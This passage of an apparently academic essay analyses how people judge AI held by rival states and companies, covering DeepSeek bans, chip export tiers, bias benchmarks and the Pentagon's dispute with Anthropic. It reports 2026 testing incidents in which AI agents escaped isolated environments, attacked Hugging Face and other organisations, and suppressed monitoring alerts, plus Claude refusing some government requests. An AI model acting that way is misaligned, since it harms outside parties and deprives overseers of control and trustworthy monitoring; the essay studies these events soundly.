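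App downloads also suggest that distrust of a country doesn't always change what people do. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* notes that DeepSeek's chatbot became the most downloaded app in both Apple's and Google's stores after its release in January 2025. But the Americans who downloaded it may not have been the ones who worried about China. Someone can also reasonably ask a Chinese chatbot for a recipe and still not want the Chinese army to have better AI.

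Chinese users may show the same preference in reverse. In Melbourne Asia Review's *Which AI do you trust?*, 17 of 20 Chinese interviewees strongly preferred Chinese AI tools, and one expressed group identity directly by calling local AI "ours". But OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their services in mainland China, so many of the 17 may also have preferred Chinese tools because they were easier to access.

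No published experiment appears to have described the same military AI system to all participants and changed only the state that owned it. Liu and colleagues measured trust and persuasion, but did not ask participants to imagine an attack. Researchers could easily adapt the scenario that Tomz and Weeks used for nuclear programmes, for instance by describing an AI system that can disable power grids and was built by Britain, India or China. They would need to ask participants separately how likely an attack was, how harmful it would be and how likely an accident was, because the holder's name could affect each answer differently.

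### Restrictions on DeepSeek

Several governments restricted DeepSeek within weeks of its success in January 2025. Italy's data protection authority ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data. Taiwan barred government agencies from using its services, and Australia removed them from government devices. South Korea suspended new downloads of the app in February.

According to the identity reading, these governments reacted to a Chinese company because they see China as a rival. Taiwan is the clearest candidate for this explanation, since China claims its territory. But Taiwan also has the strongest material reason for concern, because the Chinese government has an obvious use for data about Taiwanese officials and the legal power to demand it. As with North Korea, the hostile relationship and the evidence of danger are both present.

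Italy and South Korea fit the material reading better. The Italian authority had blocked ChatGPT, which comes from an allied country, for about a month in 2023, also over the handling of personal data. South Korea let downloads of DeepSeek resume in April 2025 after the company revised its privacy policy. An authority that objected only to the company's nationality would have had no reason to allow this, because the company was still Chinese.

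India's finance ministry treated American and Chinese AI more equally. In January 2025 it told its staff to avoid both ChatGPT and DeepSeek on office devices because they could endanger confidential documents. India has much worse relations with China than with the United States, but documents can leak through either service.

Australia's home affairs minister said his government's approach didn't depend on the country involved. Yet the government removed DeepSeek but not ChatGPT, whose American owner can also receive government demands for data. The difference could be reasonable if Australia thinks the United States is much less likely to use such data against it. In that case, the country of origin does matter, because it is evidence of how someone might use the data.

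Looking at how a government treats copies of DeepSeek's models on its own servers would help to separate the two interpretations. The worry about data going to China doesn't apply to those copies, but the worry about backdoors does.

### Chip exports sorted by country

The United States has also classified countries directly. In January 2025, shortly before leaving office, the Biden administration published a rule that divided the world into three groups. The United States and 18 partners could buy advanced AI chips with few restrictions. China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes were effectively barred from buying them. Most remaining countries faced a limit of very roughly 50,000 advanced chips each up to 2027, with exceptions for small orders and approved companies. The rule also restricted exports of the weights of the most advanced closed models.

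The three groups look much like friends, enemies and everyone else, though the middle group is a poor match. Poland, Portugal and Greece are NATO allies but were not among the 18 partners, and neither was Israel, despite its close relationship with the United States. Ireland was a partner, although it belongs to no military alliance.

The material reason for the limits was that chips sold to another country could be sent on to China, or a Chinese company could rent them where they were. This explains the limits on Singapore and Malaysia fairly well, because both are large trading centres with close commercial ties to China. It explains the limits on Poland less well, because a chip there seems no more likely to reach China than a chip in Italy. Some of the 18 partners, such as the Netherlands, Japan and Taiwan, also make equipment or chips that American export controls depend on, so Washington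 had reason to reward their cooperation whatever it thought of their intentions.

The Trump administration scrapped the rule in May 2025, before companies had to comply with most of it, and relied more on individual deals. It agreed to large chip sales to the United Arab Emirates, which is not a treaty ally and trades heavily with China. American officials had worried that the Emirati company G42 might pass technology to China. In late 2023 G42 said it would phase out Chinese hardware, and Microsoft invested 1.5 billion dollars in it the following April. Rationalists would expect the phase-out, as a costly signal, to reduce American fears, though G42 also had much to gain from sending it.

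In December 2025 Trump said that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved customers in China if the American government received 25 percent of the revenue. The H200 was less advanced than the chips Nvidia was selling elsewhere. Supporters of such sales argued they would keep Chinese companies dependent on American technology, while critics feared they would help the Chinese armed forces. Both sides saw China as a rival but disagreed about what the chips would do, so the rivalry alone didn't determine the policy.

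### How Washington and Beijing describe AI

American leaders of both parties have described AI as a contest with China. Trump's 2025 AI Action Plan begins by describing "a race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence". According to Pew Research Center, Joe Biden also wanted to keep AI from adversaries such as China, which could use it for cyberattacks or to strengthen their armed forces. Biden's reason was more specific about what China might do, whereas a race for dominance assumes only that there is a competitor. In Pew's June 2026 survey, 54 percent of Republicans and 34 percent of Democrats said it was important for the United States to be the leader in AI.

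Chinese officials have objected more to US control over who else can have AI than to how the United States might use it. China's Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023 called for all countries to share in the benefits of AI and opposed exclusive groups that hold others back. In July 2025 the Chinese premier, Li Qiang, warned that AI could become an exclusive game for a few countries and companies.

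A constructivist could point out that China presents itself in these statements as one of the developing countries that richer ones exclude. But China also has a strong material interest in open access, since American export controls cut it off from the best chips. It would probably complain about the controls even if it had no view of American intentions.

Nvidia's H20 chip raised different security concerns in the United States and China. Nvidia designed the chip to be sold in China under American export rules. Some members of Congress wanted to stop its sale because it might help China's military. In July 2025, soon after Washington had agreed to let sales resume, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether the chip contained a backdoor. Nvidia denied that it did. The suspicion had some basis, because American legislators had proposed that exported chips report their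 location, but it was also convenient for China, which wanted its companies to buy Chinese chips.

Chinese and American experts sound more alike when they discuss AI that nobody controls. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (Wasil and Durgin, 2024) collects public statements by scientists, officials and others. A Chinese standards body warned about models that can deceive people or copy themselves, and American legislators heard testimony about a "loss of control". Ya-Qin Zhang, who directs an AI institute at Tsinghua University in Beijing, compared AI to nuclear technology, which he thought humanity might have been better off not discovering. Wasil and Durgin looked for statements that acknowledged extreme risks, not a representative sample, so their collection shows that some influential people in both countries have these worries but not how common the worries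 are.

The two governments have made some use of this common ground. In November 2024, Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. On 25 September 2026, after a summit between Trump and Xi, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and regular talks that it called the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). In a statement the next day, China called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" (The Express Tribune, *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation*, 2026).

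According to the American account, both sides had agreed to the term "super intelligence". Beijing said only that it valued Washington's use of the term, Reuters reported. The difference between the two names may mean less than it seems to. The American name suggests a more powerful technology, and so perhaps a greater danger, but Trump used it four days later for a voluntary accord with American companies. The Chinese name would suit talks about any kind of AI, including trade in it.

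The next exchange is due by November 2026. Rivals can set up such a channel without becoming friends, because each wants to know whether an attack by the other's AI was an accident. The channel would reveal more about intentions if one government used it to admit an embarrassing incident, because a government that planned to use AI against the other would be less willing to do that than to attend a meeting.

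### Allies that depend on American models

American allies also worry about who controls the technology. In most of the European countries in Pew's 2025 survey, people generally did not trust the United States to regulate AI effectively. In June 2025, a Microsoft executive told a French Senate inquiry under oath that he couldn't guarantee the American government would never obtain French data without France's consent. That November, France and Germany held a summit in Berlin on reducing Europe's dependence on foreign digital technology.

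European governments could make much the same legal complaint about American AI as about Chinese AI. But they have mostly responded to American companies by looking for alternatives, and to DeepSeek with bans or warnings. A rationalist would say that these governments think the American government is less likely to misuse the data. A constructivist would say that they still regard the United States as a friend, even if a less reliable one. Economic dependence is another explanation, because banning American AI services would be far more expensive than banning DeepSeek.

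For an ally of the United States, the main danger from American AI may be losing access to it rather than being attacked with it. An American company or the American government can cut off a hospital in Paris that uses a closed model over the internet. Nobody can cut the hospital off from weights it has already downloaded, even if they come from China. Europeans who worry most about being cut off therefore have a reason to prefer a rival's open model to an ally's closed one. Countries that rely on an ally's nuclear weapons for protection have no similar alternative, because rival states don't give away warheads.

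### When only the country's name changes

Officials in several countries have begun using language models to help analyse foreign policy. If a model's assessment of an action changes because of the name of the country involved, that difference could influence the officials who use the model.

*Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds et al., 2025) tested seven models from 2024 on 400 scenarios written by experts. In one, a country has declared a border treaty void and must choose between accepting the existing border and occupying the disputed area. Putting different countries into each scenario produced more than 66,000 questions.

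The models tended to recommend force less often to China and Russia than to the United States and Britain. When they had to choose between using force and not using it, three of the seven models recommended force to the United States and Britain more than half the time, and none did so for China, Russia or India. The pattern was largely the same when Jensen and colleagues used only the scenarios that all five countries shared.

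This difference is in the advice the models gave each country, not in fear of that country. The models may have been less willing to help China and Russia use force, or may have learned from their training texts that the United States and Britain often intervene abroad. Different advice can also be sensible, because a country with stronger forces and more allies runs less risk when it uses force. All seven models are now old, and newer ones may behave differently.

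*Poli-Bias* (Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues, 2026) avoided some of these difficulties by asking about international law instead of strategy. It gave seven newer open-weight models pairs of scenarios that were identical except that the aggressor and victim were swapped. The models had to classify the act under international law, rate its severity, or defend one side. If a country's forces shell a hospital, a model's legal classification shouldn't depend on which country it was.

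Another language model scored how unevenly each pair of answers treated the two countries, from 0 to 15. All seven models treated countries in conflict or tension more unevenly than invented countries or pairs such as France and Germany, by 0.5 to 2.1 points. Scores were highest for China and Taiwan, at 5.3 on average, and lowest for Ethiopia and Eritrea, at 2.9. Scores hardly changed when the researchers hid the countries' names from the scoring model, so the scoring model's own bias can't explain much of the result.

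The two Qwen models, made by the Chinese company Alibaba, were more uneven on pairs that included China than on their other pairs, by 1.6 and 2.4 points. For the other five models, the increase was at most 0.55 points. Some of the Qwen models' unevenness came from refusing to accept that a scenario was possible when one country was the aggressor but accepting it when the countries were swapped. This could reflect a judgment that the scenario was implausible, which is closer to an inference than to a double standard, but the task was to judge an act described as having already happened.

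Abboud and colleagues therefore come close to the test in which people learn what a state has done and only its name varies, and the name still affected the models' answers. But language models don't feel threatened, and their answers reflect both their training texts and the choices of the companies that trained them. Neither study tested how a model would judge the same AI capability held by different countries.

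### Where the nuclear analogy fails

Wendt could compare 500 British weapons with 5 North Korean ones because warheads can be counted. AI capability has no similar unit. A government can count chips, but the same chips can train a model to translate documents or to choose targets, and the government may not know which models a rival has kept secret. Observers therefore have to estimate the rival's capability as well as its intentions. That leaves more room for an enemy image to affect both estimates and makes the image harder to disprove.

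AI also spreads much faster than nuclear weapons. Only nine states have nuclear weapons more than eighty years after the first test, whereas the restrictions on Mythos Preview gave defenders a head start of under five months. A state's friendship is less reassuring if everyone, including its enemies, will soon have the same capability. A fixed list of approved holders, like the one in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, is harder to draw up for AI because a country doesn't become an AI power in a single visible event like a nuclear test.

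Most uses of AI are civilian. Nuclear technology also has civilian uses, as the Shah's reactors showed, but inspectors can look for particular materials such as plutonium. Few people use a reactor themselves, whereas hundreds of millions use chatbots. In the survey by Jungherr and colleagues, belief in the general benefits of AI predicted support for its military uses better than hawkishness or trust in any major power did. Public views of a foreign country's AI may therefore depend partly on whether people like its apps, a factor that doesn't apply to missiles.

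Finally, an AI system might cause harm that its holder didn't intend. Nuclear accidents are possible too, but an AI system can also pursue a task in unexpected ways. Suppose an enemy has a 1 percent yearly chance of deliberately using a capability against the observer, and a friend has a 0.01 percent chance, which makes the enemy 100 times as dangerous. If each also has a separate 1 percent chance of losing control of it, the totals are about 2 percent and 1 percent, so the enemy is only about twice as dangerous. The more likely such accidents are, the less a holder's good intentions should reassure an observer, and the more she should care about the holder's competence.

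## How AI held by different companies is perceived

People who fear a company's AI can appeal to the government that has authority over the company, whereas a government that fears another country's AI has no higher authority to appeal to. The company's government can inspect it, fine it or order it to change. Courts can also enforce a company's contracts, which eases the problem Fearon described, that states cannot bind themselves to keep a bargain. Anarchy therefore explains less about how people see companies than about how they see states.

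The rationalist account still applies fairly well, because outsiders know little about what happens inside an AI company and have to infer its intentions and competence from its record, its stated mission and what its staff say. They also have to consider what its government might force it to do and whether a new owner would run it differently. The constructivist account needs more adapting. The public and a company may share an understanding of the company as a reliable supplier, for example, but few people see a company as a friend or an enemy in Wendt's sense.

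People trust some companies more than others to develop AI. In 2018 Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe asked 2,000 Americans how much confidence they had in various organisations to develop AI in the public's interest. Facebook ranked lowest, with about four in ten respondents expressing no confidence in it. A few months earlier, newspapers had revealed that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users. Respondents knew little about Facebook's AI and may have judged it by what they had heard about the company's conduct.

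That survey is too old to show how people see OpenAI or Anthropic now. Pew reported in 2025 that 59 percent of Americans and 55 percent of AI experts had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly, but the question was about companies in general. Jungherr and colleagues asked about trust in states. A better survey would describe the same model to every respondent and change only the developer's name.

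### The testing incidents of 2026

In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google each acknowledged that their models had entered outside organisations' systems during testing. All four companies have their headquarters in California, so they differ less from one another than any four countries do. OpenAI and Anthropic are the easiest pair to compare because METR, a nonprofit AI evaluator, investigated OpenAI's best-known incident and then began investigating Anthropic's, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

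Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. METR reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part. Anthropic disclosed that its own models had breached three organisations, according to Anadolu Agency, and Reuters later reported a fourth incident.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| **Scale** | About 700 agents took part in one attack | Three models breached three organisations, with a fourth incident disclosed later |
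| **Disclosure** | Hugging Face reported the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI said on 21 July that its agents were responsible | Anthropic reported the first three breaches on 30 July, in tests going back to April |
| **Company's explanation** | The agents escaped from a supposedly isolated test environment | The company had set up the tests wrongly |
| **Government response** | California sued in November | California's suit did not include it |
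| **Press and rivals** | The attack got wide coverage, and Anthropic's chief executive cited it as a reason to slow the whole industry | Some coverage treated the breaches as part of the same problem, and OpenAI later said every major lab had it |

The Federal Trade Commission also opened an industry-wide investigation, but Axios reported that it began before OpenAI disclosed the attack.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). He called the Hugging Face attack "the predictable result of an internal culture" that put growth ahead of safety, and said it was one of 80 known incidents. In CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, an OpenAI spokesman replied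 that the suit seemed to single out the company over a challenge every major lab had identified.

Bonta attributes the attack to OpenAI's character, while OpenAI attributes it to circumstances that all the labs share. If the labs do share those circumstances, the attack alone is weak evidence about OpenAI. Suppose an observer thinks a lab is as likely to be careless as careful, and that a careless lab has a 95 percent chance of such an incident in a year and a careful one 80 percent. News of an incident should raise her estimate that the lab is careless only from 50 to 54 percent. But Bonta also alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed earlier signs that its agents had escaped. If a careless lab is three times as likely as a careful one to do that, her estimate should rise to 78 percent. The alleged failure to act on warnings is therefore stronger evidence of carelessness than the attack, though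 no court has yet tested the allegation.

Differences in severity may explain why California sued only OpenAI. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes the incidents elsewhere, including at Amodei's own company, Anthropic, as similar but less severe. Amodei has a reason to say so, since he runs a rival company. Still, hundreds of agents cooperating in an attack nobody asked for is more alarming than a few models getting out of badly configured tests, even if those tests affected more organisations.

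The companies differ less clearly in candour. The victim reported the OpenAI attack before OpenAI did, whereas Anthropic reported its own incidents. But OpenAI made its announcement a day after finding that its agents were probably responsible. Anthropic's announcement came nine days later and covered tests going back more than three months, so the alarm over Hugging Face may have prompted Anthropic to look.

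Bonta cited OpenAI's own October report that agents inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts. If prosecutors use such admissions as evidence, a company that publishes less may look safer than one that publishes more.

OpenAI's reputation could also have influenced the decision to sue. At least eight states were already suing it over harm that ChatGPT had allegedly done to users. If so, the response depended on who held the AI, but because of what that company had allegedly done. Amodei stood to gain if people saw the attack as OpenAI's failing alone, but he called that view a mistake and urged every leading AI company to act as if the attack had happened to it. His position was fair to OpenAI, and it was also convenient for his own company, which had had incidents too.

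On this evidence, severity explains the different treatment at least as well as hostility to OpenAI does. If another lab's agents carried out an equally large attack after similar warnings and California did nothing, hostility would be a much stronger explanation.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The Pentagon went from Anthropic's customer to its adversary in a year. They disagreed over how the military could use the company's model, Claude, not over any change in what Claude could do. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* summarises the company's account, in which the Defense Department began using Claude in March 2025 under a special policy and that September insisted on "all lawful uses". Anthropic says it then agreed to drop every restriction except its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare.

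On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called the company a supply chain risk, which required military contractors to cut commercial ties with it. According to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* (2026), governments had historically reserved this label for foreign adversaries.

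The Pentagon argued that private suppliers shouldn't dictate military operations. It also doubted that Claude would work when needed. Claude had refused some requests from government users, and the two sides had disagreed about whether their contract allowed its use in an operation overseas. Anthropic argued that current models weren't reliable enough to make lethal decisions by themselves, and that AI surveillance endangered civil liberties. It also said the government was punishing it for speaking publicly about these limits.

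The company's caution about autonomous weapons matches public opinion. Jungherr and colleagues found that fully autonomous lethal force was the least supported military use of AI in all nine places they surveyed. But someone can oppose such weapons and still think elected governments, not companies, should decide whether to use them.

Courts have disagreed about the Defense Department's designation of Anthropic as a supply risk. In August, Judge Rita Lin ruled that the designation was unlawful retaliation. MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal* quotes her finding that Anthropic's technology was "no riskier" to national security than any other "black box" model. She also found that the company had no backdoor access to models in national security systems.

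In September an appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel designation under a different law by two votes to one. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports that the majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably worry that a defence system using Claude might fail to engage, because Anthropic could enforce its contractual limits through training. The majority rejected the retaliation claim, finding that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing an essential contract term. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought Congress had written the law against threats such as foreign sabotage, not against an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its products.

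In October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November, according to *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026). Two days later, the court had not decided, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought it would probably agree.

The Pentagon said the danger was that a supplier would withhold a capability, much as Europeans feared losing the use of their American aircraft. A rationalist can easily explain this concern, because the negotiations revealed that Anthropic would refuse some uses and could train its model to refuse them too. That is a good reason to buy from another company, but a weaker reason to treat Anthropic like a foreign saboteur. In an earlier ruling, described in The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon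 AI fight*, Judge Lin said that a worried Pentagon "could just stop using Claude."

The military reportedly kept using Claude in its bombing campaign in Iran. Days before the designation, Hegseth had also proposed compelling Anthropic to supply its technology. Lin considered such behaviour inconsistent with a real fear of sabotage. Hegseth's proposal may be consistent with that fear, because a buyer who depends more on a product has more to fear from the supplier who controls it. The combat use is harder to reconcile with it, although the military may have needed time to replace Claude.

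A norm about who may decide on the use of force explains more. After the September ruling, Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, celebrated that no private company would "insert their opinions in the chain of command." That objection would apply to any supplier that insisted on limits. But Lin found that the department had raised Anthropic's risk level because of how the company dealt with the press, which doesn't affect whether Claude works. The Pentagon seems to have genuinely objected to the company's terms, but also to have punished it for other reasons. To separate the two motives, one would need to know how it would have treated a company that refused the same uses quietly.

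### Building what one warns against

Anthropic's opponents have used its warnings about AI against it. Foretek (2026) reports in *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight* that a Trump-aligned think tank supported the Pentagon partly by citing the company's statements about the threats from advanced models. People who share Anthropic's fears ask why a company that believes its own warnings would build AI.

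Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, answers that the size of the risk depends on how developers build AI, and that Anthropic can make the whole industry more careful by competing in it. He calls this a "Race to the Top". The argument needs five premises, though he doesn't set them out in this form:

1. Others will build powerful AI whatever Anthropic does.
2. Some of them would be less careful.
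3. A careful company among the leaders can make the others more careful.
4. This reduces the risk by more than the company increases it by speeding up the race.
5. The company is careful and will remain so under commercial pressure.

Others will very likely build powerful AI, since Chinese developers already publish models not far behind the American ones. But they might build it later if the leading developers gave them less to copy and less reason to hurry. The premise that others will build it can also stop being true. Many scientists joined the American atomic bomb project for fear of a German bomb, and Joseph Rotblat was almost the only one to leave when he learned, in late 1944, that Germany wasn't close to having one.

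Some developers are surely less careful than Anthropic, but every company can say this about its rivals. If four companies each claim to be the most careful, at least three are wrong. A company knows its own precautions in detail and hears mostly about its rivals' failures, so even an honest company could easily overrate itself. Each may then speed up development because it fears the others, as in a security dilemma.

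Amodei supports the claim that careful companies influence others with an example from hiring. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice attracted them to Anthropic, and says those companies then become much more interested in it. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz suspects that some candidates cite such practices because they want the job. Better evidence came in September, when OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match Anthropic's pledge to admit outside evaluators.

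The premise about speed is the weakest. Suppose the risk of a catastrophe would be 10 percent without the careful company, and that its example cuts this by a fifth, to 8 percent. If the faster race then raises the risk by more than a quarter, the company has made things worse. Nobody can estimate either effect with much confidence. Amodei acknowledges that being ahead speeds up the field, and that a company that is behind can still get others to raise their standards, though less effectively. Mowshowitz takes this as a reason not to lead, because leading encourages others to race towards more powerful AI as well as towards better safety. He also thinks even Anthropic's precautions are far from adequate.

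Amodei says Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. If true, that is some evidence that it will stay careful, but its commercial temptations are growing. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow and is preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf concludes that the industry shouldn't police itself, even if Amodei is sincere. Amodei partly agrees, since he proposes laws that would require risk assessments, audits and limits on how fast AI can improve itself.

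The argument could justify a careful company in joining the race, if one more competitor doesn't affect the race too much. But outsiders can't use it to identify which company is careful, because a careless one would make the same argument.

### Embedded evaluators as reassurance

In his September essay, Amodei proposed that evaluators from independent organisations work inside each AI company with access like an employee's, verify that the company keeps its safety commitments, and report incidents. This is an attempt at costly reassurance, like the gestures in Kydd's model.

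Much of the risk a company takes in admitting evaluators comes from what they might find and publish. Suppose 90 percent of careful companies and 70 percent of careless ones would admit evaluators whose reports they could control. If an observer initially thinks a company is equally likely to be careful or careless, seeing it admit these evaluators should lower her estimate that it is careless only from 50 to 44 percent. If the evaluators could go anywhere and publish freely, perhaps 80 percent of careful companies but only 20 percent of careless ones would admit them, and her estimate should fall from 50 to 20 percent.

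Anthropic and OpenAI at first wanted more control over independent reviews than their public statements suggested. Amodei had said evaluators should publish key findings "without editorial control", but Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* cites two people who said that on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over publication. Anthropic said this didn't accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI denied wanting approval rights over full reports.

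Reuters reports in *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* that Anthropic later gave six METR employees office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as its own risk assessors, except to customer data, legally privileged information and the design of its models. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions. METR may publicly question these without revealing the redacted material. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access, and some need its approval to publish.

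OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes one of them, under which six people will spend four months examining whether models try to undermine the company's control over the models. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes another, which lasts six weeks. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports one safety researcher's complaints that only two of the four organisations seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to more staff and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

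These terms fall short of the "employee-like access" Altman had promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reaches the same conclusion, though he thinks OpenAI chose credible partners and is glad it did so voluntarily. Altman's pledge was also less informative than Amodei's, because refusing to match a rival so soon after the Hugging Face attack would have looked bad. Short agreements also give evaluators who hope for a renewal a reason to be tactful.

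The dismissal of three OpenAI employees in October made the programme look even less reassuring. In CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), two of them say they believe the company fired them over how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI says they broke its rules on sensitive information. Whoever is right, evaluators will learn less if other employees now hesitate to speak to them.

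The amount a company spends on these arrangements is a poor measure of what it gives up for them. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that Anthropic and the consulting company Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of evaluation over five years. But the two companies already run a joint business group, and Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for its work. A careless company might gladly spend a large sum on an evaluator with a reason to please it. METR's right to publish findings that Anthropic dislikes is a more convincing gesture, although Anthropic gives up almost nothing until METR uses that right.

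Even if inviting evaluators proves little, their findings are evidence that can inform the public. But a clean report would still leave considerable doubt. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of the research group Redwood Research says it is very difficult to ensure that results reveal much beyond the specific settings of a test. Evaluators also cannot rule out that a government will later compel a company to do something it would have refused.

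METR now has agreements with both OpenAI and Anthropic. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that METR will assess the alignment and monitoring of models in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. METR's access at the two companies differs too much for a direct comparison. If METR had the same access at both and found similar weaknesses, people who still feared one company's models much more than the other's would need a reason outside the evaluations, such as who might take control of the company next.
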